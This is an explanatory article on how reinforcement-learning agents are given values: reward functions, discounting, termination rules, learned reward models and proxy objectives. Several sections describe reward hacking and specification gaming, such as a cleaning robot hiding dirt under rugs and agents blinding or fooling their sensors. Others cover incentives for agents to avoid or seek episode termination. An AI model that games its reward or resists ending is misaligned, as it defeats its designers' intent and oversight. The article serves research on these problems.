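# Fixed and learned value specifications in reinforcement-learning agents

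## What is a value specification, and when is it fixed, learned or revisable?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it high numerical rewards. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and chatbots. The designers determine what counts as good for the agent, mainly through the reward function, the rule that assigns a number to what happens at each step. They also choose how much a late reward counts against an early one, when an attempt ends, and by what measure people will judge the trained agent. Together, the reward function and these other choices make up the agent's value specification.

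Designers usually choose the value specification before the agent acts. If the agent later gets a new camera, learns a new way to encode what it sees, or replaces its whole model of the world, the old specification may no longer pick out what the designers meant. This problem worries writers in both embodied cognitive science, which studies how having a body shapes a mind, and AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

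### How the agent learns

A robot vacuum cleaner reads its camera and bumper sensors several times a second. After each reading, its software picks an action (drive, turn, switch on the suction), which changes the flat slightly. The software also receives a reward, perhaps +1 whenever dirt lands in the bin and 0 otherwise. Then the cycle repeats.

*Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field by Murphy (2025), distinguishes the state, the observation and the agent's internal state. The state is how the world is. For a robot vacuum, this might be the positions of the dirt and of the objects in its way (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*). The observation is what the robot's sensors detect of the state, which is usually noisy and never covers the whole flat at once. The internal state is the agent's running summary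 of past observations and actions. The robot needs this summary because two doors can look identical to its camera, and only a record of its route can show which one it is facing.

Much of the theory deals with a simpler case, the Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the full state, as a chess program nearly does. A household robot faces a partially observable Markov decision process, which is harder because the robot gets only observations and has to infer the rest of the state.

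The rule that turns the internal state into an action is the policy. Learning consists in changing the policy so that the return grows, the return being the sum of rewards over an episode or a lifetime. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Murphy calculates that with $\gamma = 0.99$, a single reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the quicker route is worth slightly more. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. A robot that takes ten steps a second with $\gamma = 0.95$ has a horizon of about two seconds. Dirt that it could reach in a minute is 600 steps away, and the reward for it shrinks to less than a trillionth of its size. The robot therefore has practically no incentive to cross the flat, although its reward function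 assigns the same +1 to dirt everywhere. Discounting is therefore part of the value specification. The termination condition is also part of it. This is the rule that ends an episode, for example when the battery runs out, after which no more reward counts.

### Two meanings of "value"

Most reinforcement-learning agents also learn a value function, an estimate of the return still to come from a given state. The name causes a good deal of trouble, because the value function is a forecast and sets no standard of its own. One common learning rule, temporal-difference learning, makes the difference visible:

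$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $s$ is the state the robot has just left, $s'$ is the state it has entered, $r$ is the reward it received on the way, and $\eta$ is a small step size. Suppose the robot currently estimates the value of the hallway at 0.5 and the living room at 0.8. It drives from the hallway to the living room and collects no reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the estimate for the hallway rises to $0.5 + 0.1 \times (0.72 - 0.5) = 0.522$, because the discounted value of the living room, $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, is higher than the old estimate for the hallway.

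The rule changes $V$ and takes $r$ as it comes. If the robot overrates the hallway, later trips will correct the estimate. If the designer has put the +1 on the wrong event, no number of trips will correct that, and the value function will settle into an accurate forecast of the wrong thing. Someone who holds that such agents learn their values from experience and someone who holds that their values are built in can therefore both be right, the one about $V$ and the other about $r$. The dispute over built-in values concerns the reward and the rest of the specification. (Whether a reward can express every goal in the first place, as the "reward hypothesis" has it, is a separate matter, and Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count that hypothesis among the field's dogmas.)

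### Fixed, learned and revisable specifications

A fixed specification is written by people before the agent acts and is not changed afterwards. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a small example in which a simulated cleaning robot moves on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one holding a disposal bin. The hand-written reward function models a cheap sensor and counts the cells that do not register as dirty. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or drop a rug over the dirt, and the sensor score rises by the same amount either way.

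Osei trained a neural network on this score for 500 episodes, and the resulting policy reached 23 of a possible 24 points. It laid two rugs and delivered nothing to the bin, so it scored 0 on a second measure, which gives one point per delivery and was not used in training. The sensor score, which the agent trains on, is usually called a proxy reward, and the delivery count, which measures what the designer wanted, is called an evaluation criterion. One trained agent on one layout is weak evidence of how often this happens, but Osei also compared two hand-coded policies across 20 random layouts. The policy that always covers dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor score and the one that always delivers it averaged 23.9, so training on that score does not favor delivering dirt over covering it.

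Osei then rewrote the reward to penalize each rug and any dirt still in the robot's grip at the end, and trained a second agent using some demonstrations. This agent laid no rugs and delivered two of the four pieces of dirt. The new reward was also a fixed specification, because it could not change once the second agent had started.

A learned specification comes from data. In the best-known method, people watch pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and pick the better one. Engineers adjust a neural network, the reward model, until it gives the preferred clips higher scores, and the agent then trains on those scores. Everitt and colleagues note that designers often use learned specifications because good reward functions are hard to write from scratch. For example, designers don't have to define a tidy room if people can recognise one. The data can also come from sources other than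 human comparisons. Murphy describes MineCLIP, a reward model for the video game Minecraft trained on a large collection of videos with accompanying text. It scores how well the last few frames of play match a goal written in plain English, such as shearing a sheep for wool.

"Learned" describes how a specification was produced, and a learned specification often can no longer change. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early catalogue of ways machine-learning systems can go wrong, considers training the reward function in advance, separately from the agent, so that the agent cannot influence it. The reward function then cannot learn anything further, which the paper expects may create weaknesses of its own. From the agent's first step onwards, a frozen reward model behaves just like a hand-written score. If it scores the pattern of a new carpet as crumbs, it will keep doing so for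 as long as the robot runs. A proposal to replace fixed values with learned ones is therefore incomplete unless it specifies when the learning stops.

A revisable specification is one that people or the agent itself can still change while the agent is in use. Everitt and colleagues allow for a channel through which the user updates the reward function, and one of their hypothetical agents receives such updates wirelessly from its manufacturer. A vacuum maker, for example, might hear that its machines are swallowing earrings, send out an amended reward function, and amend it again a month later because the machines have begun to avoid anything shiny. That specification is revisable even if every line of it is hand-written. An amendment changes the robot's behaviour only once the robot has learned further or planned again, because its policy and value function were learned under the old reward.

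### What a reward can be computed from

A reward function needs an input, and the most direct choice is the true state. Osei's count of deliveries can use the true state because the simulation records where every piece of dirt is. In a real flat there is no such record, so designers have to use something a machine can measure.

A reward function can depend on the agent's observations. In the standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might close its eyes. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar agent in a grid, whose reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in a goal area. Certain tiles add a fake diamond to the agent's view, so an agent that fills its view with fakes and then walks to the goal collects the maximum reward without moving any diamonds. In principle, according to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, some reward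 function over the whole history of actions and observations always matches the true objective, but it is often far too complicated to use.

The reward and the policy can depend on different observations. In Osei's grid, the robot's input distinguishes a covered cell from a clean one, but the sensor score treats them the same, so sharper perception would have changed nothing. Separate inputs can even make matters worse. Everitt and colleagues observe that when the agent and reward function share a camera, spoiling the picture deprives the agent of information it needs to act, and that using two cameras removes this deterrent.

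The remaining option is to compute the reward from the agent's internal model of the world. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes this as a remedy for agents that deceive their own sensors. Hibbard gives the example of being unable to see or hear the family dogs, but concluding that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. This judgement rests on a mental model built from earlier observations, so closing one's eyes would not make it more favourable. Similarly, a vacuum cleaner rewarded this way would gain nothing by covering its camera, because its model would still contain the crumbs under the sofa. The drawback is that the reward function must interpret the model correctly, so it depends on how the model is built.

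### Three ways in which perception can change

When the sensors change, for example because the owner fits a new camera or dust settles on the lens, the same state produces different signals. Everitt and colleagues write the observation as $O_t = O(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state and $\Theta_t$ represents how the relevant features of the state appear in the signal. A change of sensors is a change in $\Theta_t$. Some variation in the signal is harmless, since the picture shifts every time the robot turns and any sensible reward function allows for that. Problems start when the variation goes beyond the range the reward function's designer planned for.

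The learned representation can change while the sensors stay the same, for instance when the robot's network is trained further. Everitt and colleagues give a minimal example in which one model encodes 90 per cent confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another encodes the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose state 1 means "the floor is clean", the reward function returns the first number, and retraining switches the robot from the first encoding to the second. The reward then falls from 0.9 to 0.1, although the floor, the camera and the degree of confidence are the same. The reward function is unchanged but now encourages the opposite behaviour. Once someone notices the problem, it is easy to fix, because swapping the two numbers translates the new encoding into the old one.

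An agent's ontology is the set of things and states it uses to model the world. When the ontology changes, the old value specification may have no translation into the new one. Suppose the vacuum's first model divides the floor into cells, each either dirty or clean, and a better model replaces it that tracks particles of many sizes drifting through the air and settling on surfaces. The new model contains no dirty cells. One could define them in terms of particles, but the old specification doesn't specify how many particles, or of what size, make a cell dirty, because that question could not come up in the old model.

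Hibbard encountered a related problem with agents that learn their models. The designer has to write the specification before the model exists, as a set of descriptions (texts, images, measurements) for the agent to match against whatever structures it later finds. The descriptions may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard accepts that the method cannot work in arbitrary environments but expects it to work in the physical world, where designers know roughly what there is to find. That expectation is reasonable for the first match, but less so for an agent that later replaces its model with a better one. In practice, different kinds of change also happen together, since a new camera often requires retraining, which changes the agent's internal encoding.

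Enactive cognitive science treats perceiving as something a living thing does as part of maintaining itself. Critics from this school object that a standard written in advance assumes one way of perceiving the world, and no longer identifies what is good once the agent perceives differently. This objection can be raised against reinforcement learning because, as Rafiee and Sutton (2026) describe it in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, the agent evaluates its own behaviour through experience but uses criteria that the reward function imposes from outside.

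## What can a reward function express of what its designer wants?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. If this reward hypothesis is true, a designer who gets the wrong behaviour has picked the wrong numbers, and the right ones exist. But some goals may be impossible to write as a reward function, even for an agent whose perception never changes, and choosing the numbers more carefully would not help with those goals.

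### Five conditions on a goal

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are the sequences of observations and actions an agent goes through. Because chance plays a part, the preferences also cover gambles, such as a 70 per cent chance of one history and a 30 per cent chance of another. A reward function expresses the goal if it ranks all these gambles in the same order as the preferences do. Such a reward function exists only if the preferences meet five conditions, four of which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

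Completeness requires that, for any two gambles, the designer either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A designer who cannot rank a just outcome against a merciful one, but is not indifferent between them, violates completeness.

Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Suppose an owner would rather have a quiet robot vacuum than a fast one, a fast one than a thorough one, and a thorough one than a quiet one. No three numbers can represent these preferences, because the number for the quiet vacuum would have to be larger than itself.

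Independence means that mixing the same third possibility into two gambles does not change which is better. Goals that include a limit can break this condition. Suppose an owner wants as much dirt collected as possible, provided the robot breaks no more than one ornament per run on average. A careful run collects 4 units of dirt and breaks one ornament, while a rough run collects 10 units and breaks two. The owner prefers the careful run, because the rough one exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot runs or stays in its dock. The careful option then averages 2 units and half an ornament, and the rough option averages 5 units and one ornament. Both are now within the limit, so the owner prefers the rough option. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal for constrained Markov decision processes, the standard way of writing down goals with limits.

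Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. An owner who thinks that no amount of cleaning justifies any risk to the cat violates this. Let A be a spotless flat, B a slightly dusty one and C an injured cat. The owner prefers A to B, but any chance of C, however small, makes the gamble worse than B, so no gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A designer can attach a huge finite penalty to C, but the agent will still accept a small enough risk of C to get A instead of B.

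Preferences that meet these four conditions correspond to a score for whole histories. One can turn that score into a reward by paying the agent, at each step, the amount by which the step raises the score. The trouble is that this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and neither the agent nor the designer may be able to remember it all. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, makes a Markov reward possible. In terms of the score $u$, it requires that

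$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two possible futures, $t$ is a single step that comes before either of them, and $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. The same opening step may therefore shrink the difference between two futures, but it may not reverse their order. A taste for compensation violates this. Suppose a coin toss pays an agent 0 or 1, the agent then chooses a further 0 or 1, and the designer dislikes variance so strongly that a steady total matters more than a high one. The agent should choose 1 after a 0, and 0 after a 1, so the best second choice depends on the first payment. A Markov reward that ignores the first payment cannot produce this behaviour.

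The main theorem, which has a computer-checked proof, is that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some Markov reward and discount function express them. The preferences determine both the reward (up to scale) and the discount $\gamma(t)$, so the designer can no longer choose the discount freely.

The theorem comes in two versions. In one, the preferences range over what the agent observes and does. If a robot gets a new camera with new kinds of signal, the old preferences do not cover those signals, so the theorem supplies no reward for them. The other version uses the designer's observations, which may include things the agent never sees. Changing the agent's sensors then does not change the reward, provided that someone or something keeps making the designer's observations.

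### A task that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study whether a reward function can express the behaviour a designer wants. In their simplest kind of task, the designer lists the acceptable policies and looks for a reward function that makes all of them optimal and every other policy worse. They prove that for some tasks no such function exists.

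Here is a household version of one of their examples. A robot cleans the kitchen and then the living room, and in each room it can brush or mop. The owner wants it to use each tool once and doesn't care in which order. Let $b_1$ and $m_1$ be the rewards for brushing and mopping in the kitchen, and $b_2$ and $m_2$ the rewards in the living room. The two acceptable policies earn $b_1 + \gamma m_2$ and $m_1 + \gamma b_2$. The two unacceptable ones, which use the same tool twice, earn $b_1 + \gamma b_2$ and $m_1 + \gamma m_2$. Adding up each pair gives

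$$(b_1 + \gamma m_2) + (m_1 + \gamma b_2) = (b_1 + \gamma b_2) + (m_1 + \gamma m_2)$$

The two acceptable policies always earn the same total reward as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. For example, if the designer gives a reward of 1 for brushing the kitchen and 1 for mopping the living room, with no discounting, brush-then-mop earns 2, mop-then-brush earns 0, and each unacceptable policy earns 1.

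The task becomes easy if the state includes a record of which tool the robot used in the kitchen. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for using the other tool in the living room. According to Bowling and colleagues, later work by Abel's group found a general procedure for adding such information to the state. What a Markov reward can express therefore depends on the information in its input. If the reward is computed from the robot's learned representation, and retraining removes the record of the first tool, the reward can no longer express this goal.

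Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function in a finite environment or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. People rarely want a random set of policies, so these figures are a poor guide to how often reward functions fail to express real tasks, but they show that the failures aren't confined to one contrived example.

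Another of their results concerns designers who don't know which environment the agent will face. A task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. The theorem covers environments that share states and actions but differ in what the actions lead to. A reward fixed in advance may therefore fail to express the task if the world behaves differently than expected. The theorem does not cover an agent that perceives the same world in a new way.

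### Values without a common scale

A scalar reward ranks every pair of experiences, but *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, by Abel and colleagues, questions completeness, the assumption that any two can be compared. Some philosophers hold that certain values, such as happiness and justice, are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Other values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures them, as with a walk on the beach and a breakfast. The paper quotes the philosopher Ruth Chang, who remarks that a stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass.

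One might reply that the designer can give the two the same number. But indifference is a different attitude. If I am indifferent between two holidays, a ten-pound discount on one should settle the matter, whereas someone torn between a career in medicine and one in music will not usually decide because the medical school has lowered its fees by ten pounds. A reward function can represent the first attitude and not the second. (Completeness by itself rules out only incomparability. It takes the other conditions as well to put everything on one numerical scale.)

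How much this matters depends on the task. A self-driving taxi has to trade safety against punctuality and energy use at every junction, and its designers will have settled that trade-off in some form, even if they never expressed it as a number. Abel and colleagues conclude that designers should know what they give up by using a reward and should stay open to other ways of describing goals.

### The designer's score and the agent's reward

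A reward function that expresses the goal perfectly may still be the wrong one to give the agent. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguish a score for the agent's whole life, which they call fitness because they have evolution in mind, from the reward the agent learns from. Designers often treat the two as one function. The best reward is the one that leads the agent to the highest average score across the environments it might face.

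Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions on a simulated animal that lived for 75,000 time steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The animal's score went up by one for each step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to the score, but the animal could not eat while thirsty. Many of the reward functions led to higher scores than any that depended on hunger alone, and all of these penalised thirst. The best penalty was small, with the reward only 0.04 lower when the animal was both hungry and thirsty than when it was only hungry. Reward functions that gave too much weight to water kept the animal from being thirsty but also kept it from eating enough.

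The animal needed the extra reward because it was a limited learner. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) shows how such limits matter, including limits on what the agent can see. A simulated bird looks for a worm at the ends of three corridors, and each time it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer's score is the number of worms eaten. When the bird could see the worm and plan at least eight moves ahead, the score was as good a reward as any.

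In a second experiment, the bird could detect the worm only when standing on it. The bird still planned ahead without limit, but its model could not predict where the worm would be. With the designer's score as its reward, it ate a worm about every 116,000 steps, whereas a bird moving at random ate one every 167. The best reward that Sorg and colleagues found gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions the bird had not recently taken in the same place. With that reward, it ate a worm about every 13 steps. A bird that kept track of where it had already looked ate one every 9 steps.

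The designer's goal was the same in both experiments, but the difference in eyesight changed which reward served it. If someone restored the short-sighted bird's vision and left its reward unchanged, the bird would probably keep collecting the novelty bonus when it could fly straight to the worm. Better perception can therefore make a well-chosen reward a bad one, although the score remains as valid as before. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would need no reward other than the score.

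Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward design problem as a formula:

$$R^{*} \in \arg\max_{R}\; S(L(E, R),\, I)$$

Here $I$ is the designer's instruction, $E$ the environment, $L$ the learning algorithm, which turns a reward $R$ into a policy, and $S$ the score for how well the policy follows the instruction. The formula includes $L$, so a different learning algorithm may need a different reward. Someone also has to choose $S$. For example, in one of the paper's tasks, a simulated humanoid had to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. An earlier automatic method, which revised rewards using success rates and other numerical statistics, produced a humanoid that threw the package to the target. This counted as a success on the benchmark, and only a judgement of the video showed that the humanoid had not followed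 the instruction.

### Hints that leave the goal alone

Designers often add rewards for progress because the real reward comes too late to learn from. This practice, called reward shaping, can accidentally change the goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), illustrates this with a cyclist on a line of four positions leading to a goal. Each move along the line gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward gives 2 and a move back gives −1. Going forward and back then gives a net reward of 1 each time, so a cyclist who does this forever accumulates more reward than one who finishes. Similarly, in a 1998 simulation, a learning cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point because its designers rewarded progress and did not penalise moving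 away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to the ordinary reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the line, a move forward still gives a reward of 2, but a move back gives −4. Going forward and back then gives a total of −2, the same as without the hints.

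Over a whole history, all the potentials cancel except that of the starting state, which the policy cannot change. The agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on entering a state $s'$ and loses $\Phi(s')$ one step later, which discounting reduces to the same amount. (When episodes end, the final state's potential must also be accounted for.) The added reward therefore leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Ng and colleagues also prove that no other form of added reward guarantees this unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* extends the analysis to all changes of reward that preserve the optimal policies.

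When an agent learns a reward from data, many different rewards can fit the same behaviour. Combining several kinds of data removes some of this ambiguity, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022).

Wiewiora (2011) proves that an agent with potential-based hints makes the same updates as one that receives no hints but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. The hints thus work as a first guess about where reward lies, which experience can correct. The short-sighted bird's novelty bonus is not potential-based, because a bird that keeps circling keeps earning it.

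Potential-based hints are also robust to changes in perception. They cancel out for any bounded potentials, including ones computed from a camera image, as long as the designer subtracts at each step the same number that was added at the step before. If a new camera makes the potentials misleading, the agent learns more slowly, but its goal stays the same. This guarantee covers only the hints, so an underlying reward that also depends on the camera can still go wrong.

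### Proxies written before the environment is known

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to specify in a proxy reward to make it safe for a very capable agent. In their model, a function $r^*$ gives the designer's true score for each outcome, between −1 and 1. The designer chooses a proxy $\hat r$ without knowing what the environment makes possible. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. A reward model trained on human choices also counts as a proxy if its training ends before the agent starts to learn about the environment.

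The model has two reference points. The first is the best true score, on average, of a policy chosen with no information at all. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there, useless and harmless. The second, $\bar V$, is the best average true score that results when a capable agent fully optimises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. In the cases that concern them, the second is near zero and far below the first, because such an agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary standard. They choose a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two and call anything below it catastrophic. Their main theorem is that an agent can reach the threshold only if

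$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the proxy contains about the true score. On the right, $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome where this average is highest. The other factor measures how far the threshold is above what an unrelated reward would achieve, and $\bar\sigma$ is the spread of what that reward would achieve.

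The division by $p$ is easiest to see in a simple case. Suppose outcomes fall into 1,000 groups, and the environment allows only the outcomes in one group. The agent will choose the allowed outcome that the proxy ranks highest. Since the designer doesn't know which group will be allowed, the proxy must rank a good outcome first in nearly every group, and picking out each one takes some information.

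If the threshold is 0.5 and the value for the unrelated reward is 0.01, the second factor is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a thousand, the designer must supply at least 2,300 bits, or about 300 characters of plain text. If $p$ is one in a trillion, the minimum is about 290 gigabytes. The theorem is therefore alarming only if $p$ is tiny. Marklund and colleagues argue that $p$ is tiny, at least for a coding agent whose outcomes are entire future records of prompts, data and logs. They informally estimate that one such record might take terabytes to specify and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of them.

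The theorem also assumes that the true scores of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other. Human preferences are related, however, and someone who objects to a blackout in Leeds will object to one in Bradford. A second theorem allows for this by sorting outcomes into groups with the same score, and $p$ then becomes the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance can be just as small, but they assume that the outcomes within a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If the groups are broad, such as all futures in which the power stays on, a capable agent could nearly always reach a good one, and the required information falls to a few bits. The theorem further assumes that what designers want is unrelated to what is possible, although people tend to want things that are attainable.

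The result also covers only rewards for outcomes, not rewards for the actions themselves, such as one for imitating a human. Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a proxy with very little information can do some good if the agent optimises it only weakly. They expect that updating the proxy while the agent acts would help, but leave open when this would prevent catastrophe.

The model does not represent changes in perception. The agent knows its environment from the start and fails because it competently pursues a flawed proxy, which would happen even with perfect, unchanging sensors. The model can accommodate a new camera if outcomes are sequences of observations, because the camera then changes which sequences the agent can bring about, and the designer had to write the proxy without knowing this. It cannot accommodate an agent that adopts a new ontology, because the true score and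 the proxy must both apply to one fixed set of outcomes. The theorem thus gives critics of fixed values some support, but for a different reason from the one they offer.

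## How do termination conditions and evaluation criteria carry values of their own?

Once an episode ends, the agent collects no more reward, which is good or bad for the agent depending on what it would have collected by continuing. The rule that ends episodes can therefore encourage or discourage behaviour, even if the reward function gives no reward or penalty for ending.

### Why zero is not neutral

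Most theory treats the end of an episode as a move into an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every later step gives a reward of 0. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes two environments that isolate the effect of this zero reward. In both, the agent can move between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state, which ends the episode. Every step gives a reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−.

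Suppose the time limit is ten steps. The first two rows below show the agent's total reward in each environment if it continues to the limit and if it stops at once.

| Reward per step | Reward per step after the end | Carry on for ten steps | Stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | −10 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −10 | −19 |

Every reward is 2 lower in EarlyTerm− than in EarlyTerm+. The environments are otherwise identical, yet the agent should carry on in EarlyTerm+ and stop in EarlyTerm−. If every episode had to last ten steps, the lower rewards would reduce all totals by 20 and leave the best policy unchanged. Adding a constant $c$ to each reward adds $cT$ to the undiscounted return of an episode of $T$ steps, so a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes.

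In the last row, the designer also subtracts points after the end. An agent that stops after one step then loses 1 for that step and 2 for each of the nine remaining steps. Carrying on is again better by nine points, as in EarlyTerm+.

The same reversal holds for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that such an agent avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative and seeks certain death immediately if they are all negative. The range of the rewards determines how strongly the agent tries to preserve itself, whether or not the designer considered this.

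Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, measured the effect on a simulated cart that balances a two-part pendulum. Kobayashi shifted the rewards so that they were all positive in one version of the task and all negative in another. When the value after termination was set to zero, one algorithm averaged 8,662 points in the positive version and 35.5 in the negative version, where dropping the pendulum stopped the negative rewards.

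Kobayashi's remedy is to underestimate the value of whatever follows an ending, which raised the two scores to 9,358 and 8,132. This is also a value judgement, because it treats every ending as worse than carrying on. That is appropriate when a pendulum has fallen, but not when a robot has finished its job. Kobayashi accepts this because an agent that keeps exploring after a success does less harm than one that learns to fail.

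### Survival bias and termination bias

Learned rewards can have the same problem. In adversarial imitation learning, a discriminator network estimates the probability $D$ that a given step came from an expert's demonstration rather than the agent. The agent earns more reward for steps that look more like the expert's. Designers commonly turn $D$ into a reward with $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, or $\log D$, which is never positive.

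*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how the positive formula can fail. The expert goes from a start through a middle state to a goal, where the episode ends. A detour goes from the start to the middle, back to the start, and then through the middle to the goal. The discriminator assigns $D = 1/2$ to the step from start to middle, which makes up half of each route, and $D = 2/3$ to the final step, which makes up half of the expert's route and a quarter of the detour. The rewards for these steps are about 0.30 and 0.48, and the reward for the step back is zero. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route returns 0.77 and the detour returns 1.06, so the agent does better by taking the detour than by imitating the expert.

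Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call this survival bias. They consider a perfect discriminator that pays $R$ for each expert step and nothing for any other. An agent one step from the goal can finish and earn $R$, or it can alternate forever between a wrong step and an expert step, which returns

$$\gamma R + \gamma^3 R + \gamma^5 R + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,R$$

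The return from looping is at least $R$, the return from finishing, whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ is about 0.618 or more. At the usual value of 0.99, it is about 50 times as large.

The negative formula produces termination bias, in which the agent ends the episode as soon as it can. This can look like success when reaching the goal is the only way to end an episode. In simple grid tasks of this kind, Jena and colleagues fixed $D$ at 0.5 for every step, so the reward contained no information about the expert, but the agents still learned to reach the goal.

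Such biases make it hard to tell whether an imitation method works. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of a well-known method, generative adversarial imitation learning. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. A benchmark that rewards staying upright would favour the implementations that prolong episodes, even if they imitate the expert badly.

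Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by also learning a reward for the end state. They add a marker to the state that shows whether the episode is over, and the discriminator learns from the demonstrations whether being in the end state is typical of the expert. If the learned reward is $r_{\text{end}}$, ending the episode adds $\gamma r_{\text{end}}/(1-\gamma)$ to the return. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is 99 times $r_{\text{end}}$, so a small error in $r_{\text{end}}$ can outweigh the other rewards in a short episode.

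The repair also assumes that all endings are alike. In one of Jena and colleagues' tasks, the agent must open a red door and then a blue one, but the episode ends when the blue door opens, even if the red one is still closed. Because the expert's episodes always end, the end state earns a high reward, which an agent can also collect by going straight to the blue door. In their tests, agents with a learned end-state reward settled on poor policies in tasks with several possible endings.

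Jena and colleagues did better with the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which can be positive or negative, so an agent loses on a wrong step what it gained on an expert one. However, their averages come from only three runs each. Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that agents often learn to end the episode under an earlier method with the same formula, because the discriminator easily recognises the agent's steps early in training and most rewards are therefore negative.

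Rewards learned from human comparisons leave a similar gap. In the standard model, the chance that someone prefers one clip to another depends on the difference between their summed rewards. If the clips are equally long, adding a constant to every reward leaves this difference unchanged. The comparisons therefore cannot show whether an ordinary step should count as +1 or −1, and someone has to decide. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) force all their estimated returns to have the same sign, partly because this helps the agent learn. In a task that can end early, the sign helps determine whether the agent will try to prolong it.

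### When the clock runs out

Engineers often stop a simulation after a fixed number of steps so that the agent can practise from a different starting point. The agent has neither failed nor finished, and in a real deployment it would carry on. Practitioners now call this "truncation" and reserve "termination" for endings that are part of the task.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, described treating the one as the other as a common mistake. When an agent updates its value function, it moves its estimate towards a target $y$. They proposed

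$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task has ended} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a robot vacuum's practice run stops in a half-clean flat, where the robot expects a further return of 5. If the software records the stop as a termination, the robot learns to expect no further return from that point. If it records a truncation, the learning target includes the 5, discounted by one step.

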